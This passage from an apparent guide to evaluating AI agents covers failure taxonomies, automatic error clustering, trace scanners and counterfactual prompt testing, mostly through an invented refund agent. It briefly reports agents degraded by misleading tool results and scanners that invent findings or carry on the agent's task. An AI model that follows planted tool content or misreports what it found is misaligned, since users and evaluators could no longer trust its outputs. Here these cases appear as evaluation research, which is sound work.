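Counting errors only in failed runs makes every common error look like a cause of failure. Pitre and colleagues therefore examined 500 debates that had ended with the right answer. At least one error appeared in 91% of them. The table compares them with failed debates on the same mix of question sets:

| Share of debates containing the error | Successful | Failed |
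|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 35% | 35% |
| Errors in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors appear in about one in three debates, whether the debate fails or succeeds, so finding one doesn't help predict how a debate will end. Someone who read only the failures would miss this and might conclude that better reasoning was the remedy. Debates in which the agents hold on to a wrong interpretation are much more likely to fail. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on whether agents recover from their mistakes.

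The conclusion is plausible, but the table makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. The model that labelled the successful debates wasn't told how they had ended, while the prompt for the failed ones presupposed failure. This may have led the model to search the failures more thoroughly for serious errors. The different prompts clearly affected the labelling of minor communication errors, which appeared in 35% of successes and 18% of failures. The researchers attribute this odd result mostly to the prompts, so they interpret only large gaps.

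Some definitions also include the outcome. The taxonomy defines a recovery failure as a group's failure to repair its answer or to keep the better-supported one. A debate that ends with the right answer can hardly meet that definition, so part of the gap follows from the definition itself. To avoid this, evaluators should define errors by what the agent did and hide the outcome from the labelers, in both failed and successful runs.

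Suppose the shop reads both the wrongful and the correct approvals made by the invented refund agent, and finds that the agent never opened the order record in 30% of each. The shop should fix this fault because the policy requires the check, but it has not yet found out why the agent approves invalid requests. Even if the agent skipped the record much more often in failed runs than in successful ones, that would not show that skipping it caused the failures, since difficult requests might cause both.

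### Using one agent's categories for another

A published taxonomy can save weeks of work if it fits. Li, Bahsoon and Chen compared their 65 types of failure with the 14 in MAST and found that 63% of the 1,196 failures they had collected from GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. When they inspected 50 of the 1,196 individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39, compared with 33 predicted from the comparison of types. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, so the exact share of failures that MAST cannot express is uncertain.

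Much of the mismatch arises because the taxonomies serve different purposes. MAST describes how agents fail when they work together, and it divides those failures into finer categories. Almost half of the GitHub failures originated outside the agent, for example in an unavailable external service. A shop with a single refund agent would have little use for categories about disagreements between agents, but it would need several for faults in the order database and the payment tool.

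Even where the categories fit, their frequencies can differ greatly between tools. Liu and colleagues drew up their initial categories from one tool and could apply them to two others. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of them, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence of stages, and in 51% of its failed cases it looked for the fault in the wrong part of the code. The other two choose each step as they go. In about half of their failed cases, something went wrong while they were testing and revising a repair, a stage that Agentless doesn't have.

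Pooling models can distort such comparisons. Zhou and colleagues compared OpenCode and ZeroClaw, two programs that run a language model as an agent, on a set of difficult questions. Among wrong answers, repetitive cycles appeared in 37% of OpenCode's runs and 39% of ZeroClaw's, which looks like a tie. With each of the three models separately, however, OpenCode repeated itself less:

| Wrong answers with repetitive cycles | OpenCode | ZeroClaw |
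|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 19% | 33% |
| Kimi | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen | 66% | 77% |

Qwen repeats itself far more than the other models, and it produced 40% of OpenCode's wrong answers in the sample but only 22% of ZeroClaw's. This difference raised OpenCode's overall repetition rate and hid most of its advantage over ZeroClaw.

If the shop in this invented example replaced the model behind its refund agent, it could keep the codebook as a starting point. It would still have to take free-form notes on a new sample to look for errors that the old agent never made, and count the errors in every category again.

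## Grouping errors automatically and checking the groups

Liu and colleagues spent about four person-hours on each case when sorting errors by hand. A team with thousands of failed runs can have software do a rough sort instead. This produces error clusters, which are groups of similar errors that may not share a cause. The software can group errors by how similar their descriptions are, or have a language model sort the descriptions one at a time.

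### Grouping by distance

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, applied the distance method to wrong answers from language models:

1. A language model compares each wrong answer with the right one and describes the error.
2. An embedding model turns the question and the error description into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.
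3. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN finds regions where the vectors are crowded.
4. A language model reads a few failures from the centre of each cluster and a few from its edge, and describes what they have in common. It sees each edge failure next to a similar question that the tested model answered correctly, which helps it to say where the problem stops.

HDBSCAN estimates the density around each vector from the distances to its nearest neighbours. It then gradually lowers the density it requires for a cluster and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of densities. The evaluator sets the minimum cluster size but doesn't have to choose the number of clusters. HDBSCAN labels vectors in sparse regions as noise and assigns them to no cluster.

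In *ProbeLLM*, the noise made up 32% to 51% of the failures, depending on the model tested, so a list of clusters may leave out half of the errors. Rare errors are especially likely to be missing, because there may be too few of them to form a cluster.

The choice of text to cluster matters as much as the algorithm. Vectors made from the questions alone tend to group failures by topic, which is why step 2 includes the error description. Descriptions of outcomes cause a similar problem. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani et al., 2026) shows two runs of one airline task that both went wrong over a payment. In one, the agent never checked the details of the existing booking and so failed to cancel it, which made the final payment wrong. In the other, it invented a price of $2,613, which was more than the real cost, and never made the booking. A cluster called "payment errors" would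 combine these two faults, although they need different fixes.

### Sorting with a language model

Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, designed a procedure that resembles the way a person sorts a pile of notes. It starts from the cases that scored badly on the task's own measure:

1. For each case, the model reads the input, the reference answer and the system's response. It names the most important visible issue in one or two sentences.
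2. The first issue opens the first group. The model gives the group a short name and a description, and its count starts at 1.
3. For each later issue, the model reads the current list of groups and decides whether the issue belongs to one of them.
4. If it does, that group's count rises by 1. If not, the model opens a new group with a name and a description general enough to cover other cases.
5. After the last case, the list of groups and counts is the report.

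Unlike HDBSCAN, this procedure assigns every issue to a group and gives each group a readable name. But it has no step for merging or splitting groups later, so the first few cases can influence the whole list of groups. An evaluator can check for this by shuffling the cases and rerunning the procedure.

To test the descriptions, Chirkova and colleagues wrote down the issue in 297 failed cases from 12 datasets, which included translation, school mathematics and question answering. GPT-4o's descriptions matched theirs in 66.3% of cases, and those from the best model, Qwen-2.5-32B, matched in 68.7%. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 94% on turning pizza orders into a structured format to 19% on questions from a lifestyle forum. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check whether two descriptions matched. Strong models like it agreed with a human on 85% to 90% of 50 test cases, so the match rates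 are approximate.

In some of the mismatches, GPT-4o described the error accurately but left out the cause, which a developer needs to know to fix it. In one case, the human wrote that the response had stopped early because it reached the length limit, while GPT-4o wrote only that the response was incomplete.

### The adjusted Rand index

Two groupings can be identical even if their names differ, so a comparison has to use pairs of errors. The groupings agree on a pair if both put the two errors together or both keep them apart. The share of pairs on which they agree is the Rand index, R. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects it for chance in the same way as kappa:

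ARI = (R − Rₑ) / (1 − Rₑ)

Here Rₑ is the expected value of R when the errors are shuffled at random among groups of the same sizes. An ARI of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose a person sorts six errors of the invented refund agent into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while an algorithm sorts them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The two groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so R is 0.67. Rₑ is 0.51, and the ARI is 0.16 / 0.49 = 0.32. Moving one error lowers the ARI from 1 to 0.32, which shows how sensitive it is in small samples.

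Chirkova and colleagues compared automatic groupings with human ones on the real cases. They also built synthetic data by having GPT-4o rephrase a fixed set of issues many times, so that the correct groups were known:

| ARI with the correct or human grouping | Real cases | Synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one issue at a time | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, all issues in one prompt | 0.15 | 0.63 |
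| Gemini 2 Flash, all issues in one prompt | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The synthetic issues had clear boundaries and correct descriptions. On real cases, a third of the descriptions didn't match the human's, and these mistakes carried over into the groups. They can't be the whole explanation, because on school mathematics GPT-4o named the right issue in 88% of cases and the ARI was still only 0.04. That dataset has 17 cases, so grouping a few of them differently could have produced the low score. The study also has no second human grouping of the same cases, so nobody knows what ARI two people would reach. The vectors for HDBSCAN came from BERT, a language model from 2018, and a newer model would probably give a better result.

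Putting everything in one prompt worked about as well on real cases, which came in sets of at most 38, but it failed on large sets. GPT-4o's ARI fell from 1 to 0.05 as the synthetic data grew from 100 to 1,000 issues.

### Newer results for agents

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches on 1,244 failures from 22 pairings of a model with the software that runs it. Each failure's description states the mistake, the condition that triggered it, the stage of the task and the correction. *ProbeAgent* links two failures if their vectors are very close, and a language model decides whether to link doubtful pairs.

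Linking similar pairs of errors can put unrelated errors in the same group, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C even though A and C have little in common. *ProbeAgent* therefore also requires the average similarity within a group to exceed the greatest similarity between any member and any outsider. In a test on 961 failures, removing this requirement reduced the number of groups from 505 to 23, one of which contained 650 failures.

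The groups seem accurate. The researchers held back a quarter of the 1,244 failures and had a model assign them to groups using only the descriptions. In a second comparison, a model confirmed 88.5% of the assignments. Two people then judged 30 failures, each paired once with its own group's description and once with a similar description from another group. On average, they accepted 90% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83% of the wrong ones. The 88.5% excludes failures that the model assigned to no group, and 30 failures is a small sample. *ProbeAgent* reports no ARI, so these figures don't show whether its groups would match human ones better than those of Chirkova and colleagues.

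Because the groups are so precise, they are also tiny. The 1,244 failures fell into 565 groups, about two failures each, and the largest had 15. The method split 264 failures that would all be "incomplete" under a fixed list of categories into 163 groups. A developer can act on a description like "stops after computing without saving the file", but can't estimate an error rate from two examples.

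*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) generates a codebook from an agent's traces and accepts it only if independent annotators apply it consistently to traces that weren't used to write it. Because two language models can agree on labels that don't match what people see, the paper also compares the generated categories with expert labels on TRAIL, a benchmark of agent traces. The generated categories recovered those labels better than TRAIL's own handwritten categories did.

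### The intruder test

An intruder test checks whether a cluster makes sense to people. A reviewer sees, for example, four errors from one cluster and an intruder from another, in random order, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. A reviewer who guessed in 30 trials would have less than a 3% chance of finding 11 or more intruders.

*ProbeLLM* also used human reviewers to assess whether its clusters were coherent. The difficulty of such a test depends on the intruder, the error taken from another cluster. If four errors concern refund dates and the fifth concerns a password, anyone can spot the fifth, and the result is weak evidence that the cluster is coherent. The evaluator should draw intruders from the most similar cluster, as *ProbeAgent* did when it chose its wrong descriptions. Even then, reviewers may recognise a shared topic or phrase rather than a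 shared fault.

### Permutation tests

Clustering algorithms usually find clusters even in data that have none. A permutation test shuffles the data many times and repeats the measurement each time to estimate how strong the grouping would look by chance.

In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) clustered 1,253 test questions, mainly by which of 18 models failed on them, and checked the clusters with a permutation test. He measured their separation with the silhouette, which compares each question's average distance to the rest of its cluster (a) with its average distance to the nearest other cluster (b), as (b − a) / max(a, b). A value near 1 means tight, separate clusters, and a value near 0 means that they overlap. Saban then shuffled each model's passes and failures among the questions, which keeps every model's pass rate but removes any tendency of models to fail on the same questions. The real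 data scored 0.140, while 1,000 shuffled versions averaged −0.085 and none reached 0.140.

This test is less decisive than it looks because Saban kept the original clusters and only recalculated their score on the shuffled data. The algorithm had fitted those clusters to the real data, so they would fit shuffled data worse even if the real data had no structure. A fair test runs the clustering again on every shuffled version. Saban avoided this because 1,000 reruns would have taken too much computation, but 99 would be enough to show a probability as low as 1%.

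His stronger evidence comes from models that had no part in forming the clusters. He rebuilt the clusters without one model, then used the most similar remaining model to predict which clusters the excluded model would fail on. The predictions had an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the remaining models.

### Stability across runs and settings

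Many clustering pipelines involve random steps. When Saban repeated his analysis, he got 23 clusters instead of 25. An evaluator should therefore repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, including having a model write the descriptions, and calculate the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between each pair of results. It also helps to check whether the cluster of interest reappears. If 36 errors form one cluster in one run but are spread over five in the next, that cluster is a poor basis for further work.

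The choice of settings can change the clusters more than the random seed does. Saban's method gives one weight to the wording of a question and another to the pattern of failures, and different weights produced between 8 and 25 clusters. The number of clusters therefore doesn't measure how many faults an agent has. A stable cluster can also be wrong, because an algorithm that groups errors by topic rather than by fault will do so on every run.

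### Why a cluster needs fresh data

Testing a cluster on the data that suggested it makes the cluster look stronger than it is. Suppose someone draws 1,000 numbers from a single bell curve and splits them at the middle. The averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, which will look like overwhelming evidence of two groups on an ordinary statistical test, even though the split created the difference. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes the same effect in clustering and calls the practice "double dipping".

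*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) found that false alarms can persist even when one dataset defines the clusters and an independent one tests them. If the evaluator assigns each new case to the cluster it most resembles and then tests whether the clusters differ in the same features, the assignment itself creates a difference. Statistical corrections that account for how the clusters were chosen depend on assumptions about how the data vary. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) reports that having to estimate this variation forces a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting real differences.

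An evaluator of agents can more simply define the cluster by something visible in the request. Because membership then doesn't depend on whether the agent made an error, new requests that fit the definition give an unbiased estimate of the cluster's error rate.

### The stated-date cluster

Suppose automatic grouping of the invented refund agent's 80 errors puts 36 of them in one cluster. In all of them, the customer states a delivery date that contradicts the order record. The cluster contains 45% of the errors, but as with errors sorted by hand, the shop has to compare them with the successes. It looks for contradictory dates among the 920 correct decisions and finds 12:

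| | Errors | Correct decisions | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated date contradicts the record | 36 | 12 | 48 | 75% |
| All other requests | 44 | 908 | 952 | 4.6% |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 | 8% |

The agent fails on 36 of the 48 requests with contradictory dates, or three quarters of them. If it had handled 800 such requests correctly instead of 12, the same 36 errors would have meant an error rate of about 4%, lower than the 4.6% on other requests. If the shop could reduce the error rate on contradictory dates to 4.6%, about 46 of the 80 errors would remain, and the agreement rate would rise from 92% to 95.4%.

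When a team examines many properties, a misleading cluster can appear by chance. Suppose the shop looked at 20 unrelated properties, each present in 48 requests and none connected with errors. At an error rate of 8%, each set would contain about four errors on average, but the probability that at least one set contains eight or more is about one half. To allow for this, the shop can use a permutation test. It shuffles the 80 errors among the 1,000 requests, records the highest error rate for any of the properties it examined, and repeats this many times.

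A count of 36 is far too high for chance to explain, so the connection with contradictory dates is almost certainly real. But the 75% may be too high, because the shop noticed the contradictory dates by reading the errors and may have defined "contradictory" to fit them, for example by ignoring differences of a day or two. The 95% confidence interval of 61% to 85% doesn't account for this possible bias.

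The shop should now write down exactly what counts as a contradiction, collect new requests that meet the definition, and count the agent's errors on them. Repeating the original 48 requests would only show how consistently the agent handles those. Fewer than 5% of requests qualify, so the shop needs a detector to find them.

### From a cluster to a detector

A detector is an automatic check that finds every run with a given property, whether the run succeeded or failed. Dubois and colleagues call it a scanner. Their seven-step pipeline uses Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI developed with Meridian Labs and that can scan thousands of traces in parallel. In finding the cluster, the shop has already taken the first three steps: it has a purpose, a collection of traces and some experience of reading them. For the invented refund agent, the other four might look like this:

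1. **Question.** The shop narrows its purpose to a visible signal: the customer gives a delivery date at least three days from the one in the record.
2. **Scanner.** A language model finds the date in the customer's message and quotes the sentence. Ordinary code compares it with the record, since this part needs no judgement.
3. **Validation.** People who can't see the scanner's results label a sample of runs.
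4. **Use.** The shop scans new traces and calculates the error rate on the runs found.

Dubois and colleagues recommend marking clearly in the scanner's prompt where the trace begins and ends, because scanners sometimes carry on with the agent's task instead of grading the trace. Scanners also sometimes report things that aren't there, so they recommend requiring the scanner to cite the relevant lines, which reduces such claims. They also recommend including examples that match the definition and examples that don't. Here, "it came last week" would be a useful borderline case.

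The validation sample must include runs that the scanner did not flag. Suppose the scanner flags 500 of 10,000 new runs, and people confirm 90 of the 100 flagged runs they read, which suggests 450 real contradictions. They also read 100 of the 9,500 unflagged runs and find one contradiction. At that rate, the scanner has missed about 95 contradictions and found 83% of the total. This estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the rate among unflagged runs is 0.2% to 5.4%. The scanner may have found as few as 46% of the contradictions. To narrow that range, the shop would have to read more unflagged runs, or first use a broader scanner to find any message that mentions a date.

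### Docent

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, finds clusters of errors and then measures them. A user describes a question, and a coding agent writes an "analysis plan" made up of database queries and reading steps. The queries select and count runs, and always give the same result on the same data. The reading steps send text to a language model. In a typical plan, a model reads each of 100 traces separately and describes any attempt to open a missing file. Another call then groups all the descriptions by cause.

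That last call is the single-prompt method that worked for GPT-4o on 100 synthetic issues and failed on 1,000. Newer models may handle more issues, but users should still test this on their data. Transluce also suggests clustering again within each cluster until the groups are specific enough to act on, which keeps each prompt smaller.

Docent can also compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task. Transluce used this to investigate why the coding agent GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Transluce instructed a model to check whether avoiding the identified mistake had mattered to the successful runs. Such a comparison is better evidence than a list of errors from failed runs alone, because both runs involve the same difficulties, but it still depends on a model's reading of two traces that may differ in many ways.

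Every claim in a Docent report cites the runs behind it. Each step of the plan can cite only the material it received directly, so a reader checking a summary of summaries has to trace it back through the earlier steps.

### One cluster, several possible causes

Even a stable cluster with a high error rate on new data only suggests a possible cause, which may lie outside the agent. In one group of simulated attacks on a computer system, Saban found that the judge's errors made its reported success rate differ by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate of attacks that actually ran.

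*ProbeAgent* offers some evidence of how often a plausible explanation fails. After a model had explained why a run failed, the software built new tasks with the same supposed trigger but different data or a different subject, and checked whether the agent repeated the mistake. Of the 94 explanations tested on at least three new tasks, there were 48 for which the agent never repeated the mistake and only 20 for which it did so in at least two thirds of the tasks. Some of the 48 may still be right, since an agent can make a mistake once and avoid it later by luck, or the new tasks may not have included the real trigger. But an evaluator shouldn't assume that an explanation is correct just because it fits the trace.

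Chong and colleagues added the errors they had found to the agents' instructions and saw gains of up to 8% to 10% on their measures. These gains don't prove that the errors were diagnosed correctly, because extra instructions might help for other reasons, for example by making an agent check its work more carefully.

The invented refund agent's stated-date cluster has at least four possible causes. The agent may trust the customer more than the record. It may confuse the dispatch date with the delivery date. Customers who misstate the date may mostly have orders close to the 30-day limit, which are hard to decide anyway. Or the policy may not specify which date counts, in which case some of the reference labels could be wrong. Each cause needs a different fix, but any of them would produce the same 36 errors in 48 requests. To test whether the contradiction itself matters, the shop has to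 change only the stated date in a request.

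## Counterfactual prompts and the baseline they need

A counterfactual prompt is a copy of an input with one factor changed. Such prompts can show whether the stated date itself causes the invented refund agent's errors or whether requests with contradictory dates are difficult for other reasons. The shop can take requests that don't state a date, add a date to a copy of each, and compare the agent's decisions on the two versions.

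A changed decision is weak evidence on its own that the edited detail mattered, because language models often change their answers after rewording that doesn't change the meaning. So the evaluator also needs to measure how often decisions change after a baseline edit that should not matter.

### What the edit should do

Before running the agent, the evaluator has to decide how the correct answer should respond to the edit. The invented refund agent gives an example of each possibility:

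| The edit should | Example | The agent fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Reword the customer's message | The decision changes |
| Move the decision in a known direction | Add a clear photo of the damage | Approvals become less common |
| Reverse the decision | Change the delivery date in the order record from 20 days ago to 47, when the policy allows 30 | The agent still approves |

An evaluator needs prompt edits that should change the agent's decision as well as edits that should not. An agent that denied every request would look perfectly stable if tested only on the second kind.

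Good agreement with a reference doesn't guarantee that an agent responds to the facts. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) had six models recommend treatments for 224 cancer cases, then changed facts in the patients' records. Grok 4.20 agreed least with the experts' recommendations but scored highest on updating its own correctly. GPT-5 came first on agreement and fourth on updating. With only six models, the difference between the two rankings could easily be due to chance.

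Software testers used similar methods long before agents existed. In metamorphic testing, a tester compares the outputs for two related inputs, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output for either, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026). CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, included edits that should leave the output unchanged, according to *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026). For contrast sets, also from 2020, experts make small edits that usually change the correct answer.

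### Setting up the comparison

An experiment with counterfactual prompts has five steps:

1. Choose one factor, such as the delivery date that the customer states.
2. Write the edit, changing as little else as possible. Use several wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.
3. Confirm that the correct answer is what you claim. Someone who knows the rules should read the edited cases without seeing the agent's decisions.
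4. Run the agent several times on each version.
5. Write a baseline edit of similar size, run it in the same way, and compare the two effects.

Turk wrote down the correct response to each edit before running any model, which prevented him from adjusting the rules to suit the results. For example, if he changed a tumour from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model had to drop the drugs that target HER2. But when three medical professionals reviewed 100 of the results, they flagged 37 as medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 that involved surgical history. Some of these edits had added curative surgery to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that sensibly ignored such an edit scored zero. The scores for surgical history stayed low without the flagged cases, but only 20 cases remained.

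Edits can also be incomplete. Turk sometimes deleted an operation from a record in which other notes still called the patient "post-op". Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, had a similar problem with an agent that navigates websites. They disrupted the model's internal representation of the list of available actions, expecting this to change its choice. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value earlier and recovered it from its own history. An evaluator therefore has to check every place where the agent could find the edited fact.

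Such mistakes produce false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which ran more than 560,000 groups of tests on three models, still lists false alarms as a major challenge.

The fourth step matters because an agent can behave differently on identical inputs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports ten runs of each of 100 tasks, with no edits. Runs had diverged by the second step in 50.5% of tasks for a Llama model and in 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Repeated runs let an evaluator compare how often a behaviour occurs under each version. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) counts an edit as effective if it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if by at most 15. These thresholds leave out borderline edits, which suits a benchmark, but an evaluator who cares about a 20-point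 effect needs more runs and a statistical test.

### Why the baseline matters

Repeated runs can show that an edit changed the agent's behaviour, but not that the chosen factor was responsible. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, demonstrated this with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. When they swapped the gender, an 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each original question and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference of 0.8 points was well within chance, so the 14.9% alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

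Every counterfactual edit changes the prompt's wording as well as the attribute being tested. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, but the model may react to any change in wording. If the edit's effect is no larger than that of a paraphrase, the evaluator can't attribute it to gender. Yang and colleagues compare the paraphrase to a placebo. A patient who improves after taking a new drug might have improved after a sugar pill, so a drug trial measures the effects of both.

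The baseline edit has to be about as large as the edit of interest. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether patients could manage their condition at home, and paraphrased the cases to different degrees. Changing 5% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) flipped 6% of the answers, and changing 60% flipped 14%. A large edit compared with a small baseline edit will therefore look more important than it is.

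Yang and colleagues used this method to re-examine MedPerturb, a 2025 study which reported that a patient's gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. They gave two Llama 3.1 models 100 patient cases with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed resources such as tests. They edited the cases in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. They measured change in five ways, which gave 120 tests comparing the effect of an edit with that of a paraphrase of matching size.

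Only five tests remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. All five concerned colourful language and the smaller model, and none concerned gender. They come from only two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, because the five measures describe the same answers.

The choice of baseline made a large difference. Colourful language appeared to flip an extra 26% of the smaller model's answers about managing at home when the baseline was a short irrelevant sentence, but an extra 17% when it was a paraphrase of matching size. For the larger model, the excess fell from 10 percentage points to 2. Yang and colleagues also compared the edits with the variation between repeated runs of the unedited cases. The edit had a larger effect than this variation in 14 of the 24 combinations, but in 12 of those 14 its effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase.

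These results don't prove that the models are free of gender bias. One hundred cases are too few to detect small effects, especially with a correction for many tests. Paraphrases may also shift the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes a real effect harder to see. On the 919 exam questions, a 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer after 7.4% of the gender swaps and 6.0% of the paraphrases, a small but statistically significant difference. The method can still detect large effects. When Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's.

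### Measuring the change

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision differs between the original and the edited input. It is easy to explain and requires only the decisions. But it doesn't show which way decisions changed, since ten approvals that become denials count the same as ten denials that become approvals. It also misses changes in the model's probabilities that leave the decision the same. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, its most likely answer is still "yes" and the flip rate is zero.

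The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures changes in these probabilities. Let P be the probabilities of the possible answers before the edit, Q the probabilities after it, and M the average of the two. Then:

- JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)
- KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / M(k)], summed over the possible answers k

The JSD is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets of answers have nothing in common. The fall from 95% to 85% gives a JSD of about 0.02. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, tests based on the JSD reliably detected moderate effects that tests based on the flip rate mostly missed.

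Like the flip rate, the JSD doesn't show which way the edit shifted the agent's decisions. It also requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial developers don't provide. An agent reaches its decision only after several steps, so an evaluator usually has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs. Two small samples of runs will differ by chance even if the edit had no effect, so the estimated JSD will usually be above zero. The evaluator still has to compare it with the JSD for a baseline edit.

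A signed regression measures direction. It suits edits that can go either way, such as changing a man to a woman in some texts and a woman to a man in others. Yang and colleagues use the model Δᵢ = β·dᵢ + εᵢ:

- Δᵢ is the difference between the model's output for case i after the edit and its output after the baseline edit.
- dᵢ is +1 for an edit in one direction and −1 for an edit in the other.
- β is the average shift that the edit produces in the +1 direction.
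- εᵢ is the remaining variation.

They applied this to Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models had to decide whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. The output was the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse". Changing a man to a woman counted as +1, and β was about −0.5. The change reduced the odds of "professor" by roughly 40%, and chance could not explain the result.

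A directional gender bias remained after comparison with a paraphrase, but it had little practical effect on this task. The models were so confident in most of their answers that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed one. With the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7% more answers than the paraphrase did. The bias could matter more where the text leaves the person's profession unclear.

A regression can miss effects that vary between cases. If an edit raises the log-odds by 2 in half of the cases and lowers them by 2 in the other half, β is zero even though the edit strongly affected every case. The JSD would detect this. An evaluator should look at both the size and the direction of the changes.

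### The refund experiment

Suppose the shop collects 200 new requests that its refund agent should deny because the order record shows delivery more than 30 days ago. None of the customers mentions a delivery date. The shop makes two edited copies of each request. One adds a claim that the order arrived within the 30 days, such as "It arrived on 12 September". The other adds an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as "A friend told me about your shop".

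The policy says that the order record decides, so denial remains correct in all three versions. The shop runs each version several times and uses the majority decision. The claimed date flips 74 decisions, or 37%, and the irrelevant sentence flips 22, or 11%. Ten requests flip under both:

| | Irrelevant sentence flips the decision | Irrelevant sentence doesn't flip it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
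| Claimed date flips the decision | 10 | 64 | 74 |
| Claimed date doesn't flip it | 12 | 114 | 126 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

Because the same requests received both edits, the shop can use McNemar's test. The test leaves out the 124 requests on which the edits had the same effect and compares the two groups on which the effects differed, 64 requests and 12. If the edits were equally disruptive, each of these 76 requests would be equally likely to fall into either group. The test statistic is (64 − 12)² / (64 + 12) = 35.6, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. A split this uneven would occur less than once in a million times if the edits were equally disruptive.

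The size of the effect is more useful than its statistical significance. The claimed date flips decisions 26 percentage points more often than the irrelevant sentence does. The standard error of this difference is √(76 − 52²/200) / 200, or about 4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26 ± 8 points.

The shop can find the direction by counting approvals, all of which are wrong here:

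| Version | Approved | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 108 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 94 | 106 |
| Claimed date | 150 | 50 |

The irrelevant sentence turned 12 denials into approvals and 10 approvals into denials, so the changes almost cancelled out. The claimed date turned 66 denials into approvals and only 8 approvals into denials. The claimed date increased wrongful approvals by 28 percentage points compared with the irrelevant sentence, again give or take about 8.

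This is good evidence that adding the claim causes wrongful approvals, but it doesn't identify which part of the claim is responsible. The agent may be reacting to any date, or to any statement in the customer's favour. A second baseline with a harmless date, such as "I will be away from 12 September", would help to tell these two explanations apart. Fixing how the agent handles claimed dates would still leave many errors, since it wrongly approved 92 of the original requests, which contained no such claim.

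### Editing what the tools return

An agent gets much of its information from tools, so an evaluator can edit tool results as well as prompts. For the invented refund agent, the shop could change the delivery date in the order record and keep the customer's message the same. The payment tool should be simulated so that the experiment doesn't send out real refunds. A suitable baseline edit would not change the facts in the record. Rabanser and colleagues suggest changes such as reordering the fields or writing dates in another format.

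Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, varied only the tool results while keeping the agent's instructions, available actions and settings the same. The agent could search a small encyclopedia to answer questions or check facts. It received either the correct pages, no evidence at all, or misleading paragraphs:

| | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
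| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B (word overlap with the right answer) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions, GPT-4o (same measure) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy, %) | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

The agents did worse with misleading evidence than in the condition without results, so the misleading evidence did more than cancel the benefit of the tool. These differences are far too large to come from a change of wording alone. However, the models are old, and recent ones may resist misleading evidence better. The damage also depended on how long the misleading evidence continued. Qwen's score recovered to 39.1 when only the first search was misleading and later ones worked normally.

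An evaluator can also edit the request an agent sends to a tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, intercepted the first tool call and replaced one value with a wrong but valid one, for example Manchester instead of London in a weather query. The agent received the weather for Manchester and continued the task. Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22 percentage points (confidence interval 18 to 26).

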